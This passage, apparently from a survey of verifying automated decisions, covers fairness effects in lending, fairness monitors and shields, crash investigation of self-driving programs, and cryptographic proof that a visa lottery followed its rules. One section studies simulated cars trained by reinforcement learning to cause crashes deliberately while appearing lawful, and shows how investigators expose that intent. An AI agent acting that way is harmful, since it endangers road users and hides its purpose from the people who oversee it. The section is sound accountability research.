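Now a regulator requires equal approval rates. The bank could lower the large group's rate to 20 percent, but it would give up 450 good loans and 22,500 in profit. Raising the small group's rate to 70 percent costs only 7,000, so the bank does that. The 50 extra loans include 30 to people with a 40 percent chance of repaying, of whom about 18 default. The small group's average score now falls by 4 points, so the requirement has hurt the group it was meant to help.

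A smaller increase would have helped the group. At an approval rate of 40 percent, its average score rises by 8 points, which is more than it would rise without any requirement. The gain disappears at 60 percent and becomes a loss above that. Liu and colleagues call this relationship between the approval rate and the change in average score the *outcome curve*.

The bank's position on the curve depends on who applies. If the small group made up 400 of the 1,000 applicants, with the same mix of repayment chances in each group, the bank would lose too much on risky loans by lending to 70 percent of it. The most profitable equal rate would be 40 percent, and the group would gain 8 points. The same fairness requirement therefore harms the group when it makes up a tenth of the applicants but helps it when it makes up two fifths.

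Requiring equal approval rates only among people who would repay, known as equality of opportunity, does not solve the problem. In the original example, it would raise the small group's approval rate to 78 percent and lower its average score by 7 points. Liu and colleagues show that either requirement can raise or lower a group's average score, and that neither is always better. They also prove that a bank with no fairness requirement never lowers a group's average score if it makes only loans that raise borrowers' scores on average. The bank in the example meets this condition because it needs an 80 percent chance of repayment to break even, while a borrower's expected score rises once that chance reaches 67 percent.

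That result supports unconstrained lending less than it may seem to, because it assumes that the bank correctly judges everyone's chances of repaying. If the 60 applicants rated at 40 percent would repay 70 percent of the time, equal approvals would raise the small group's average score by 9.5 points. Liu and colleagues find more generally that fairness requirements do better when banks underestimate a disadvantaged group. Their model also assumes that a refusal has no effect on the score, although a person who can't borrow for a car may lose her job.

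They suggest choosing the approvals that raise the group's average score most within a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, the bank could approve 40 percent of the small group at a cost of 1,000. A verifier could check that "this policy does not lower the group's average score", but it would need a model of how loans affect people as well as a model of who applies. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a training method that doesn't need a formula for that effect, as long as someone can measure it. Raising the average can also conflict with what an applicant wants. Someone with a 40 percent chance of repaying may urgently need the loan and prefer to take the risk.

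Delayed effects can also work in favour of fairness. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when a fairer lending policy also benefits the lender, once borrowers' scores have changed. Their clearest result is for policies that reduce the burden on the worst-off group without lowering anyone's approval rate. Giving fairness too little weight in these policies leaves both the lender and the applicants worse off if approving disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than refusing them. On real credit score data, policies with small fairness weights did worse than fairer ones when the lender counted only the results of loans it made.

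They also warn that if a lender counts correct refusals as successes, its figures can improve because applicants have become less creditworthy, so more of its refusals are correct. The lender could therefore do better on a property stated in terms of accuracy while its applicants' prospects get worse.

### Monitoring a lender while it lends

A lender with no reliable population model can instead measure its fairness on its actual applicants. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) build monitors that do this without access to the lender's program. A monitor reads a stream of events, such as "an applicant from group A arrives" and "the bank refuses". After each event, it reports a confidence level and a range for the property, for example that the gap in approval rates is between 3 and 13 percentage points.

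The method assumes that the events form a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. If the current state is "an applicant from group A with a credit score of 3 is waiting", the probability of approval must not depend on who came before. The monitor isn't given these probabilities, but the method assumes that they never change.

If the monitor can see every state, its margin of error is

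$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{2t} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $t$ is the number of independent measurements, $\sigma$ is the distance between the lowest and highest possible values, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. To measure a gap in approval rates, the monitor pairs one decision from each group. The result can be anything from −1 to 1, so $\sigma$ is 2. At 95 percent confidence, a margin of five points takes about 2,950 pairs. If only one applicant in ten belongs to the smaller group, the bank has to decide about 29,500 applications first.

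The 95 percent can be a *pointwise* guarantee, under which the range is right with 95 percent probability at any one moment, or a *uniform* guarantee, under which there is a 95 percent probability that the range is never wrong. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a monitor with only the pointwise guarantee will almost surely be wrong at some time if it runs forever. A regulator who plans to act on the first alarm therefore needs the uniform guarantee, which requires wider ranges.

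Monitoring becomes far harder when part of the state is hidden. Henzinger and colleagues tested a lending simulation in which the monitor received each applicant's group and the decision but not the credit score. In this setting, the monitor needs an upper bound on the chain's *mixing time*, which is roughly how long the chain takes to forget where it started. The only bound they could compute was very cautious, at about 170,000 steps. With that bound, reducing the margin of error on the approval gap from 1 to 0.1 would take about $10^{12}$ observations. After 700 million steps, the monitor's best estimate was nearly right, but its guaranteed range still covered every possible value.

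The property language combines averages by addition, multiplication and division. It can express the difference or ratio between two approval rates, the difference in average credit score between two groups, and the average amount that qualified students spend to get into a college. It can't express individual fairness. If the monitor has access to credit scores, it can count how often applicants from different groups with the same score got different decisions within the last ten events. But this count includes only people who applied close together, whereas the proof for a loan network covers every possible pair.

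Equality of opportunity is also hard to check in practice, because checking it requires knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, and a lender sees repayments only from people to whom it lent. The monitor has to get that information from somewhere else, such as an assumption or an experiment in which the lender approves some applicants at random.

Monitoring can detect a gap in approval rates that a calculation made in advance would miss. Suppose a lender tosses a coin to choose between two configurations. One approves 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B, and the other does the reverse. Before the toss, each group's expected approval rate is 50 percent, so a property that requires equal expected rates holds. After the toss, the gap is 80 points whichever configuration was chosen, and a monitor would detect it after a few dozen applications. Henzinger and colleagues use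 a similar example with biased coins to argue for judging the run that actually happens.

A monitor can measure past decisions with almost no assumptions, since it only has to count. Cano and colleagues show that any claim about the long run requires some assumption about how the system behaves, because a record of past decisions fits both a lender that will continue as before and one that will start doing the opposite tomorrow.

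The assumption of fixed probabilities also conflicts with the lending model of Liu and colleagues, in which loans change the scores of the people who apply next. A monitor that tracked only the approval gap would report no gap while the small group's average score fell. The monitor could also track average scores, but the error formula no longer applies if those scores are changing. Henzinger and colleagues have developed separate monitors for populations that change in response to decisions, though so far only with the pointwise guarantee.

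### Shields that overrule decisions

A monitor can only raise an alarm, whereas a *fairness shield* changes some decisions before the applicant receives them. Earlier shields did nothing until the next decision would break the limit, then always reversed that decision. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a shield that acts gradually. When a new decision would widen the current gap, the shield reverses the decision with a probability that grows with the size of the gap.

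In the lending example, the bank on its own approves 70 percent of the large group and 20 percent of the small one. To hold the long-run gap at five points, the shield has to reverse 30 percent of the decisions that widen it. It turns 189 of the large group's 630 approvals into refusals and 24 of the small group's 80 refusals into approvals, which brings the approval rates to 49 and 44 percent.

Cano and colleagues prove that the gap settles at the chosen value if the bank's approval rates stay constant. They also prove a limit on the chance that the gap strays outside a tolerated range along the way. This second proof assumes that the bank's own gap already lies within that range, so it doesn't cover a bank with a gap of 50 points and a limit of ten. If the approval rates change unpredictably, no practical shield can force the gap to a single value, but a strong enough one can still keep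 it within a range in the long run.

Cano and colleagues tested their shield on the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS datasets, using runs of 500 people with a tolerated gap of 15 points and a target of at most 7.5. Their shield ended with an average gap of 2.6 points and made about 25 changes on average. Two earlier shields ended with average gaps of 3.6 and 7.2 points and made about 24 and 6 changes, respectively. The shield with the fewest changes kept the gap just inside the tolerated limit and didn't reduce it further.

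An applicant may well object when the shield reverses the decision on their case. The 189 applicants who lost their loans each had a 90 percent chance of repaying, and an honest lender would have to write to them that they were refused because they belong to the large group and lost a random draw. Two applicants with identical details can get different answers because one applied a day later. The shield therefore enforces group fairness by violating individual fairness, and a court might also object to the use of an applicant's group as a reason to reverse a decision.

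The shield can harm even the people it favours. Because it picks at random from the refused applicants, about 18 of the 24 new loans in the small group go to people with a 40 percent chance of repaying. The group's average score rises by only 0.1 points with the shield, compared with 7 points without it. A shield that first approved the 20 applicants with a 70 percent chance of repaying would do much better, but it would need data on those chances, and this one receives only groups and decisions.

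### What applicants lose when the check comes later

When a proof fails, the counterexample or failing rate concerns hypothetical applicants, and the developer can repair the program before anyone applies. A monitor's evidence consists of real refusals. The monitor needs roughly 740 pairs of decisions to show that a gap of ten percentage points isn't zero. By then, about 74 applicants from the smaller group have been refused loans they would have received at the other group's rate. The alarm helps them only if the lender reopens their cases.

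Small lenders may never get a useful answer. One that handles 500 applications a year, 50 of them from the smaller group, would have a margin of error of 38 points after the first year. Shields are also limited when there have been few decisions. After four decisions, an approval rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, so no shield could bring it between 60 and 70. Cano and colleagues therefore begin their short-term guarantee after a waiting period. They give the example of a college that evaluates its shield after two years, which leaves students who apply during those years without a guarantee.

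A lender can still prove in advance what will happen when the monitor raises an alarm. One such property is "If the whole range lies outside the tolerated gap, the software sends no further refusals until a person has reviewed the recent ones." This describes the office's workflow, so a verifier can check it without a population model. It may matter more to applicants than a precise estimate, because it limits how long a known problem can continue.

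A proof's guarantee also depended from the start on an assumed population. The hiring firm could prove that its program meets the four-fifths rule for any disadvantage of up to 1.6 places in college rank, and then monitor the applications instead of the decisions. If the difference in rank among real applicants grew beyond 1.6 places, or their experience stopped matching the model, the firm could find out before it decided on the latest batch.

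## A self-driving car crash: questions that can be asked only afterwards

After a car crash, an investigator has a single decision to explain, whereas a lender's monitor needs hundreds of decisions to detect a gap between two groups. The explanation can change how severely the law treats whoever is responsible for the crash. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) simulates such a crash and presents soid, a tool that answers questions about the program that was driving. People injured by a self-driving car have reason to ask why it acted as it did, much as applicants have reason to ask about automated decisions on their applications.

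### One crash, three explanations

In the simulation, a blue self-driving car reaches an intersection where a red car has the right of way. The red car is signalling a right turn, which would keep it out of the blue car's path. The blue car enters the intersection, the red car goes straight, and they collide. The blue car is at fault because it lacked the right of way, but its behaviour fits three explanations. A reasonable car would enter because of the signal, as human drivers commonly do. A reckless car would enter regardless of the signal. A malicious car would look for chances to cause a collision without openly breaking traffic rules, perhaps for insurance fraud.

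The law treats these cases very differently. Judson and colleagues quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". Courts usually reserve the heaviest penalties for intentional harm.

Purpose can matter less for compensation. In a talk at a 2023 seminar, recorded in the report *Accountable Software Systems* (Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues), Rüdiger Wilhelmi of the University of Konstanz explained that some activities, such as road traffic, can fall under strict liability. A victim then doesn't have to show that anyone breached a duty of care. So the driver of the red car might receive the same compensation in all three cases, but she would still want a malicious car off the road.

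A court can't observe what a human driver was thinking, so it infers a purpose when the facts show that the driver acted consistently with having one. Although a program has no mind to examine, Judson and colleagues propose to assess programs in the same way. The person or company answerable for the car would face the consequences.

### Why nobody can settle this beforehand

Before a self-driving car reaches the road, other road users would want a guarantee that it does not drive recklessly. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) gives the legal definition of recklessness as the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from the expected standard of conduct. To turn this into a property, someone would have to decide how large a "substantial" risk is, which reasons justify taking one, and where a "gross" deviation begins. The talk *Accountable Algorithms*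 observed that laws are often ambiguous because a precise specification would be politically and practically infeasible. People act on their best guess of what the law allows, and courts settle disputes afterwards.

A developer could choose a simpler property, such as "the car enters without the right of way only if the other car is signalling a turn". A verifier could check this for a small program, and the reckless and malicious cars would both fail. But the property also forbids a car from clearing the junction for an ambulance, and a malicious car could satisfy it and still cause crashes in other ways. In a later paper about the tool, *soid*, Judson and colleagues (2024) decline to call even the reckless car's behaviour inherently incorrect, because entering quickly in an emergency might prevent something worse than a minor crash.

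The recording of the crash isn't enough to determine the car's purpose, since all three cars do the same thing in it. They differ only in what they would have done in other circumstances. Purpose in this sense is a hyperproperty, because it depends on how the car's decisions vary between runs.

### Turning the program into a formula

The investigator starts from the self-driving car's log, which records values such as the other car's position and turn signal. She picks the moment when the self-driving car committed to a course of action. She then uses symbolic execution, which runs the program with symbols in place of some of those values and collects the conditions that lead to each outcome, much as CUTECat did for housing benefits.

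Here is an invented program for the blue car, where $s$ is the other car's signal, $g$ is the distance to it, and $m$ is 1 if the car moves and 0 if it waits:

```
if s = right then m = 1
else if g > 3 then m = 1
else m = 0
```

Symbolic execution finds three paths and joins them into one formula, $\Pi$:

$$(s = \text{right} \land m = 1) \lor (s \ne \text{right} \land g > 3 \land m = 1) \lor (s \ne \text{right} \land g \le 3 \land m = 0).$$

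Suppose the log contains $s = \text{right}$ and $g = 2$. The investigator can ask what the car *did*, and the solver confirms from these values that the program decided to move, which rules out a brake failure. She can also ask whether the car *would* have moved regardless of the signal. The solver searches for an exception and finds that the car waits when there is no signal. If she asks whether the car *might* have waited, the solver returns the same case as an example.

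In general, let $\varphi$ describe the changed circumstances, $F$ the recorded facts and $\beta$ the behaviour in question. The car would have done $\beta$ if

$$(\varphi \land \neg F \land \Pi) \to \beta$$

is true for all values, and it might have done $\beta$ if some values make $\varphi \land \neg F \land \Pi \land \beta$ true. The term $\neg F$ excludes the actual event, so that the crash itself can't decide a hypothetical question. A "would" answer covers every case that $\varphi$ allows, including every position within a range.

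The investigator can change the circumstances only at the chosen moment, and she asks only what the program would have decided in response. So she doesn't need a model of how other cars move, but she can't use the solver to find out whether a different decision would have avoided the crash. Each answer helps her choose the next question, as in a cross-examination.

### Two questions for three cars

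Judson and colleagues separate the three explanations with a question about the turn signal and a question about bait:

| Car | Could a different turn signal have made it wait? | If it had arrived first, with the other car not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Reckless | No | No |
| Malicious | No | Yes |

A malicious car that arrives first has no one to hit, so it waits to lure the other car into the intersection.

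To test this, they trained three versions of the decision model inside the same C program. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The reasonable version received a heavy penalty for crashing. The reckless version received no points or penalty for crashing and 2,000 points for reaching its destination. The malicious version received 500 points for crashing and only 50 for reaching its destination.

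On the signal question, soid gave the expected answers. The formal version of the bait question, however, didn't match its English wording, because it let the turn signal vary along with the other car's position instead of fixing the signal at "no turn". The answer for the reasonable car therefore had to be yes, since that car already waits for some other signals at the recorded position. The three pairs of answers (yes/yes, no/no and no/yes) still differ, but an investigator who asked only the bait question could have mistaken the reasonable car for the malicious one.

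The times below are averages of ten runs on a workstation, and the ranges cover the three cars:

| Circumstances covered | Paths through the program | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded crash only | 1 | 4.2 seconds |
| Any of three turn signals | 3 | 7.7 to 7.8 seconds |
| The same, with an irrelevant third car in the log | 3 | 16.3 to 16.7 seconds |
| Any signal, and any position of the other car within a range | 19 | 2.3 to 4.7 minutes |

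Allowing a single decimal number to vary made the analysis about 20 to 30 times slower, which Judson and colleagues acknowledge may seriously limit practical use. They also report that "would" and "might" questions took nearly the same time, which was true for the turn signals. With the range of positions, however, analyzing the malicious car took 166 seconds for one form and 280 for the other.

The tool has a graphical interface for investigators who don't know formal logic. They choose the critical moment with a slider and change the circumstances with menus.

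### A correct model in the wrong units

In the other case, a decision tree classifies people as at high or low risk of illness. One of its inputs is body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The program around the tree calculates BMI from height and weight. It is written for metres and kilograms but receives inches and pounds.

A woman who is 1.70 metres tall and weighs 100 kilograms has a BMI of 34.6. If her measurements are entered as 66.9 inches and 220.5 pounds, the program calculates a BMI of 0.05. The tree then treats her as impossibly thin and may classify her as low risk.

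The tree correctly classifies the inputs it receives. A verifier might validly prove that it never assigns low risk to an input with a BMI above 30 and high blood sugar. That proof would not protect this woman, because the tree never receives her real BMI. The code that rescaled incomes for the loan network posed the same problem.

Including the surrounding program in the proof helps, but a developer would probably still make the mistake of assuming metric inputs. An investigation after the event uses the logged figures instead, and a height of 67 metres is hard to overlook. Unlike the hospital score that predicted cost rather than need, this program uses the right quantity, so anyone who checks the units can recognise the error.

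soid confirmed in 0.8 seconds that the program had classified the recorded person as low risk. In 4 seconds it established that some other weight would have led to a high-risk result. *soid* concludes that the missing conversion contributed to the error, but the "yes" alone doesn't show this, because weight can affect the result in a correct program too. The particular weight that the solver returns could be more revealing. If the tree's cut-off were a BMI of 25, a person 67 inches tall would have to weigh about 112,000 pounds to exceed it. A more direct question would be whether the program would have classified the same person as high risk if it had received her measurements in metric units.

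### Putting a number on intent

soid leaves it to the investigator to call a car reasonable or malicious. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, define evidence of intent numerically. They model the car and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain in which the car's actions affect the probabilities of what happens next. At each moment they compute the probability of a collision for the actual car ($P$), for the driving policy most likely to cause one ($P_{\max}$) and for the policy least likely to do so ($P_{\min}$). The *intention quotient* is

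$$\rho = \frac{P - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}},$$

and the difference $P_{\max} - P_{\min}$ is the car's *scope of agency*, or how much its driving could affect the outcome.

Suppose the worst policy would hit a pedestrian with probability 0.9, the best with probability 0.1 and the car with probability 0.8. The scope is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.88, which suggests that the car behaved almost as badly as it could. On ice, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.89, in the same order. The quotient is then 0.9, but the scope is only 0.1, so the high quotient is weak evidence.

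Their simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treated a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intent and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided that the average scope was at least 0.5. In the recorded crash the scope was only 0.18. They therefore added variations in road conditions, visibility and the pedestrian's caution until they could reach a conclusion or had analysed 100 scenarios:

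| Driving program | Scenarios analysed | Quotient | Scope | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intent |

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents the same loop as one step in a process for assigning accountability.

This comes close to a property that a developer could verify before release, such as "wherever the scope exceeds 0.5, the quotient for collisions stays below 0.25". But the researchers chose those thresholds, and a court might choose others. The measure may also fail to distinguish recklessness from malice. If the surest way to hit a pedestrian is to drive on without braking, a car that ignores pedestrians will score as high as one that aims at them. Unlike soid, the method needs an accurate model of the surroundings. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only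 "incomplete evidence" of intent, partly because their model can't represent what the car's program took to be true.

### What an investigation needs

An investigator can use soid without a complete specification of good driving, but she needs the program and an authentic log, and the manufacturer may control both. The manufacturer could hand over a different version of the program, much as some carmakers installed software that changed a car's emissions during official tests. Judson and colleagues point to tamper-resistant logging and cryptographic evidence that a given program ran.

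The law can help with access. According to a talk recorded by Könighofer and colleagues, product liability law already deals with opaque products by requiring disclosure of evidence and shifting the burden of proof, so that the producer is held responsible for the lack of transparency. Welfare applicants can contest the explanation in their decision letter, which Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla check without access to the agency's model, but a car crash comes with no such letter.

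The system also has to be small enough to analyse. The simulated cars decided only whether to move, while a real self-driving car may process camera images with large neural networks. The 2024 paper leaves support for such networks to future work. Methods that work on richer driving data do not provide the same guarantee. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) describes a system that judges a driving decision by retrieving similar scenes from driving logs and crash reports, using an AI model that handles images and text. On a set of driving scenes, the retrieved precedents raised the share of preferable actions it recognised from 24 to 53 percent. An investigator could use such a system to find promising questions, but its answers would be weak evidence in court.

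The result depends most on the questions. The signal and bait questions identify the malicious car because Judson and colleagues already had three explanations in mind. A car trained to endanger cyclists could answer both just as the reasonable car does. In a trial, each side could ask its own questions, so a missing question would be less likely to go unnoticed.

Crashes involving several parties raise more questions. In another example from Judson and colleagues, a truck hides a pedestrian who is crossing against the signal. The intersection's computer mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car's own sensors identify the pedestrian correctly, but too late. If the car braked because of the warning, and would have braked harder for a pedestrian, much of the blame belongs to the intersection's computer. If the warning made no difference to the car's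 decisions, the blame shifts to the car.

Knowing who caused a crash is not enough to divide the blame. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) applies the legal "but-for" test, which asks whether the crash would have happened without a particular action. In its example, one car overtakes while another accelerates towards it. Both actions were necessary for the collision, so the test counts both as causes, but it does not determine how much each driver is to blame.

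Some of the evidence about a crash cannot be found by asking questions about the car's code. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that federal investigators faulted the company's insufficient safety culture, and that the safety driver could have avoided the crash by paying attention.

Recent proposals try to connect the two kinds of evidence. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts treat an AI system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. Courts would then trace these features back to the developers, operators and users who shaped them. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* focuses on how a company validated its system. Deploying the system without even minimal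 checks could be evidence of recklessness, and failing to build a way to discover its flaws would be negligence. Answers from soid could support either analysis, but a training file that awards 500 points for a crash would be stronger evidence against a developer than any answer about turn signals.

These answers come too late to prevent the driver's injury, but they can protect other people. Once an investigation has exposed a fault, engineers can check the next version of the program for it before release. They could require the car to wait whenever it lacks the right of way and the other car isn't signalling a turn, with any emergency exceptions the court accepted. That requirement would rule out one known form of reckless driving, though it wouldn't define reckless driving in general.

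## The US diversity visa lottery: proving that the announced rule was followed

After a car crash, an investigator depends on the manufacturer to supply an authentic log and the program that was actually driving. An agency can avoid this problem by publishing evidence when it makes a decision, in a form it can't change later. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and six colleagues, explains how, using the US diversity visa lottery as its example.

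The diversity visa programme offers about 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that have sent few immigrants to the United States. Millions of people enter the lottery, and the State Department picks about 100,000 of them at random. These winners may then apply for a visa, but nearly half never receive one.

### A randomizer that did not randomize

Under the department's regulation, a computer numbers the entries from each region of the world and puts the numbers in random order. The department then takes as many as it needs from the top of each list. For the 2012 visas, people could enter for thirty days starting October 5, 2010. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), put the number of petitions at almost 15 million, but the lower court put the number of entries at over 19 million.

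A new program was supposed to reorder the entries randomly, but as the appeals court put it, "it didn't randomize". It picked winners in the order of their original numbers, which was roughly the order in which they had entered. As a result, 98 percent of the winners had entered on the first two days. The other 2 percent won because the database left gaps on the hard drives when entries arrived too quickly, then filled those gaps with later entries.

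The State Department posted the results on May 1, 2011, and closed the website four days later after complaints. By then 22,316 people had learned that they had won, according to the July 2011 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Smirnov v. Clinton*. Some had quit their jobs, sold land or married so that a partner could come too. In its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011), the department told entrants that the results were void and that it would draw again from the original entries. Winners of the first draw sued and lost in the district court and on appeal, and most of the plaintiffs did not win the second draw.

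The plaintiffs' case depended on the meaning of "random". They argued that a computer error produces a random list in the dictionary sense, because nobody intended the result. The District Court held that the law's phrase "strictly in a random order" requires a random process that gives everyone an equal chance, not merely a result that someone could call random.

The department had tested only the program's results. According to an inspector general's memo, *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (Geisel, 2011), the testers checked whether each region had the right limit and whether the total number of winners was correct. The faulty program passed both tests. Nobody can check for equal chances by looking at one list of winners, because a fair draw could produce any list. The testers could have caught the error by running the program several times on the same entries,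 since it would have picked the same winners every time.

### Evidence as well as an equal chance

The department had promised every entry "an equal chance of being selected within each region", and entrants also wanted evidence that it had kept this promise. The pattern in the 2011 results was so obvious that an entrant from Ukraine pointed it out on a message board, but nobody would notice if an official added fifty friends to the list of winners. Kroll and colleagues report that some would-be immigrants suspect the US government of choosing people it favours. This suspicion can put winners at risk of reprisals, because others may believe that they won by secretly working for the United States, so the evidence has to convince people who never entered as well.

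A proof that the lottery program gives everyone an equal chance would not show entrants that the department had used that program, or had run it only once. An official could run a fair program repeatedly and announce the list he liked best. Publishing the code would not rule this out, and publishing the entries would reveal who had applied.

Kroll and colleagues propose a property they call *procedural regularity*, meaning that the agency announced a set of rules and applied them consistently in every case. It requires that the agency use the same rule for every decision, and that it fix and record the rule before it knows whose cases it will decide. Each decision must be reproducible from the rule and the inputs. If the rule uses random numbers, no interested party may control them.

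### A lottery with six entries

Suppose an office has one place to give away and six entries, numbered 0 to 5. Its rule is to add two numbers from 1 to 6, divide the sum by 6 and give the place to the entry whose number equals the remainder. If that entry comes from an ineligible country, the next entry on the list wins.

The office first has to fix everything that it might later want to change. It does this with a *cryptographic commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. A common way to make one is

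$$c = H(x, r),$$

where $x$ is the file, $r$ is a long random number that serves as a key, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find a different file and key that give the same string, so the office can't replace $x$ later. Nobody can work back from $c$ to $x$ either, so the file stays secret. Without the key, a commitment to a number from 1 to 6 would be useless, because anyone could compute all six strings and see which one matched.

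The office publishes a commitment to its program before entries open, and a commitment to the ordered list of entries after they close.

Two random numbers determine the winner, so if the office chose both, it could choose the winner. Instead, it picks one, say 4, and publishes a commitment to it. An outside organisation then rolls a die in public and gets 5. The office opens its commitment, and the sum, 9, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 6, so entry 3 wins. As long as either side picks at random, all six remainders are equally likely, whatever the other side does. The office must commit before the roll so that it can't choose its number to suit a favourite, and must keep the number secret until after the roll so that the organisation can't cheat in the same way.

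The visa lottery needs millions of random numbers, but a program can calculate them all from one short *seed*. Anyone who has the seed and the entries can repeat the draw exactly. Kroll and colleagues suggest building the seed from several sources, such as a public ceremony and a PIN from each applicant, so that more people have a reason to trust it.

Entrants in the small lottery can't repeat the draw themselves, because the list is secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* can convince them that a statement about the secret data is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the list contains a sealed note for each entry, marked "eligible" or "ineligible", and the office has announced that only one entry is ineligible. It can prove this as follows:

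1. The office makes newly sealed copies of the six notes, in a random order.
2. An observer tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the office shows that the copies match the originals, without opening any of them. On tails, it opens the copies, and the observer sees five marked "eligible" and one marked "ineligible", but not whose they are.

If the announcement is false, the office can't be ready for both results, so the observer has at least a one in two chance of catching it in each round. After twenty rounds, each with new copies, the chance that a false announcement goes undetected is at most about one in a million.

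More general methods can do this for a whole program. The agency publishes commitments to its rule, the inputs and the outcome, and proves that applying the rule to the inputs gives the outcome. If an entrant later goes to court, the judge can order the agency to open the commitments and check that the files are the ones it committed to.

### Easy to agree on, and easy to satisfy

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could have asked for such a proof, since each had reason to want the county to use the same formula for every defendant. Write $f$ for the committed program, $x_i$ for the data on person $i$, $s$ for the seed and $y_i$ for the decision. The central requirement is that

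$$y_i = f(x_i, s) \text{ for every } i.$$

This property contains no rates, tolerances or population model, and nobody has to decide which people are similar. It also has a basis in US law, because courts have long held that due process requires general rules, not rules designed for individual cases.

The property is easy to agree on partly because it requires so little. Kroll and colleagues say that it does not guarantee the rule is good policy. The office's rule in the small lottery is unfair because, if entry 1 is ineligible, entry 2 wins whenever the remainder is 1 or 2, which gives it two chances in six while the other eligible entries have one. If the office follows this rule exactly, all its cryptographic proofs will still succeed. The entrants are unlikely to notice the unfairness, because they don't know which entry is ineligible. A verifier could find the fault by checking the program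 against the equal-chance property, and the office could fix it by drawing again whenever an ineligible entry comes up.

The 2011 draw could have passed the same check, because the department could have committed to its faulty program in advance and then proved that this program produced the announced winners. For this reason, Kroll and colleagues also want an oversight body to confirm that the committed code implements the law. Formal verification could help the body do this, and the commitments would show that the department used the verified program.

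The inputs can also be false. In a footnote, Kroll and colleagues concede that the department could add invented entries and give any winning ones to people of its choice. If the office in the example added four invented entries, each real entry's chance would fall from about one in six to one in ten, and the proof would still succeed. Methods from research on secure electronic voting can rule this out, but they are not simple.

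Winning the draw gives a person only the right to apply for a visa. A proof that the draw followed the announced rule would not help winners who are then refused visas, or people who cannot register for a draw at all. In December 2025 the State Department told consular officers to refuse all diversity visas, after a mass shooting at Brown University whose suspect had entered the country through the programme. In *Ivanov v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found this unlawful in August 2026 but granted relief only to the people who had sued and their families. The department has also not opened registration for the 2027 lottery. Rahman (2026) reports in *Green card update* that a court ordered it to do so, but an appeals court suspended the order on October 29, and a would-be entrant filed a new lawsuit on November 1.

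### Keeping evidence for later questions

Kroll and colleagues warn computer scientists not to expect a complete specification from legislators. A majority may agree only on vague wording. Legislators may also worry about situations they can't foresee, or may not know which solution works best and want to leave room for experiments. Since courts settle such gaps only afterwards, Kroll and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems that match a specification and that overseers can also review later.

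Inspectors found that the faulty lottery program had picked several members of the same families. Suppose a court later asks whether relatives still win together more often than chance would explain. The department could calculate the answer and prove it without naming anyone if it had committed to all the entries, including addresses, but not if it had kept only the winners' entry numbers. Designers therefore have to decide what to record before they know what they will be asked. Kroll and colleagues accept that overseers may be unable to certify a property that the system was not designed to support.

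Kroll and colleagues are more critical of vague laws when software applies them. A programmer who fills a gap in the law settles the question for everyone for as long as the software is in use, usually without expertise in the policy or any accountability to voters. The makers of tachograph software did this when they chose which week a Sunday night shift counts against. Kroll and colleagues suggest that agencies publish guidance for developers and work with them to identify the properties that a program should provably have. They also suggest expiry dates for software, so that someone has to review its interpretation of the law.

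Later review can't always correct a faulty result. The courts let the State Department redraw the lottery because the first draw was unlawful. But in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a firefighters' exam because of their racial pattern. Kroll and colleagues infer that an agency may break the law by correcting discriminatory results afterwards, so it is safer to design against discrimination from the start.

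### Proofs about learned models

The lottery program only has to sort a list. A large neural network may perform billions of multiplications for one answer, and a full proof has to cover all of them. *ZKTorch* (2025) and *Jolt Atlas* (2026) report times for small language models, while *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a larger one:

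| Proof system | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jolt Atlas*, on a laptop | 250,000 | 14 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| *ZKTorch* | 117 million | 599 seconds | 12 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

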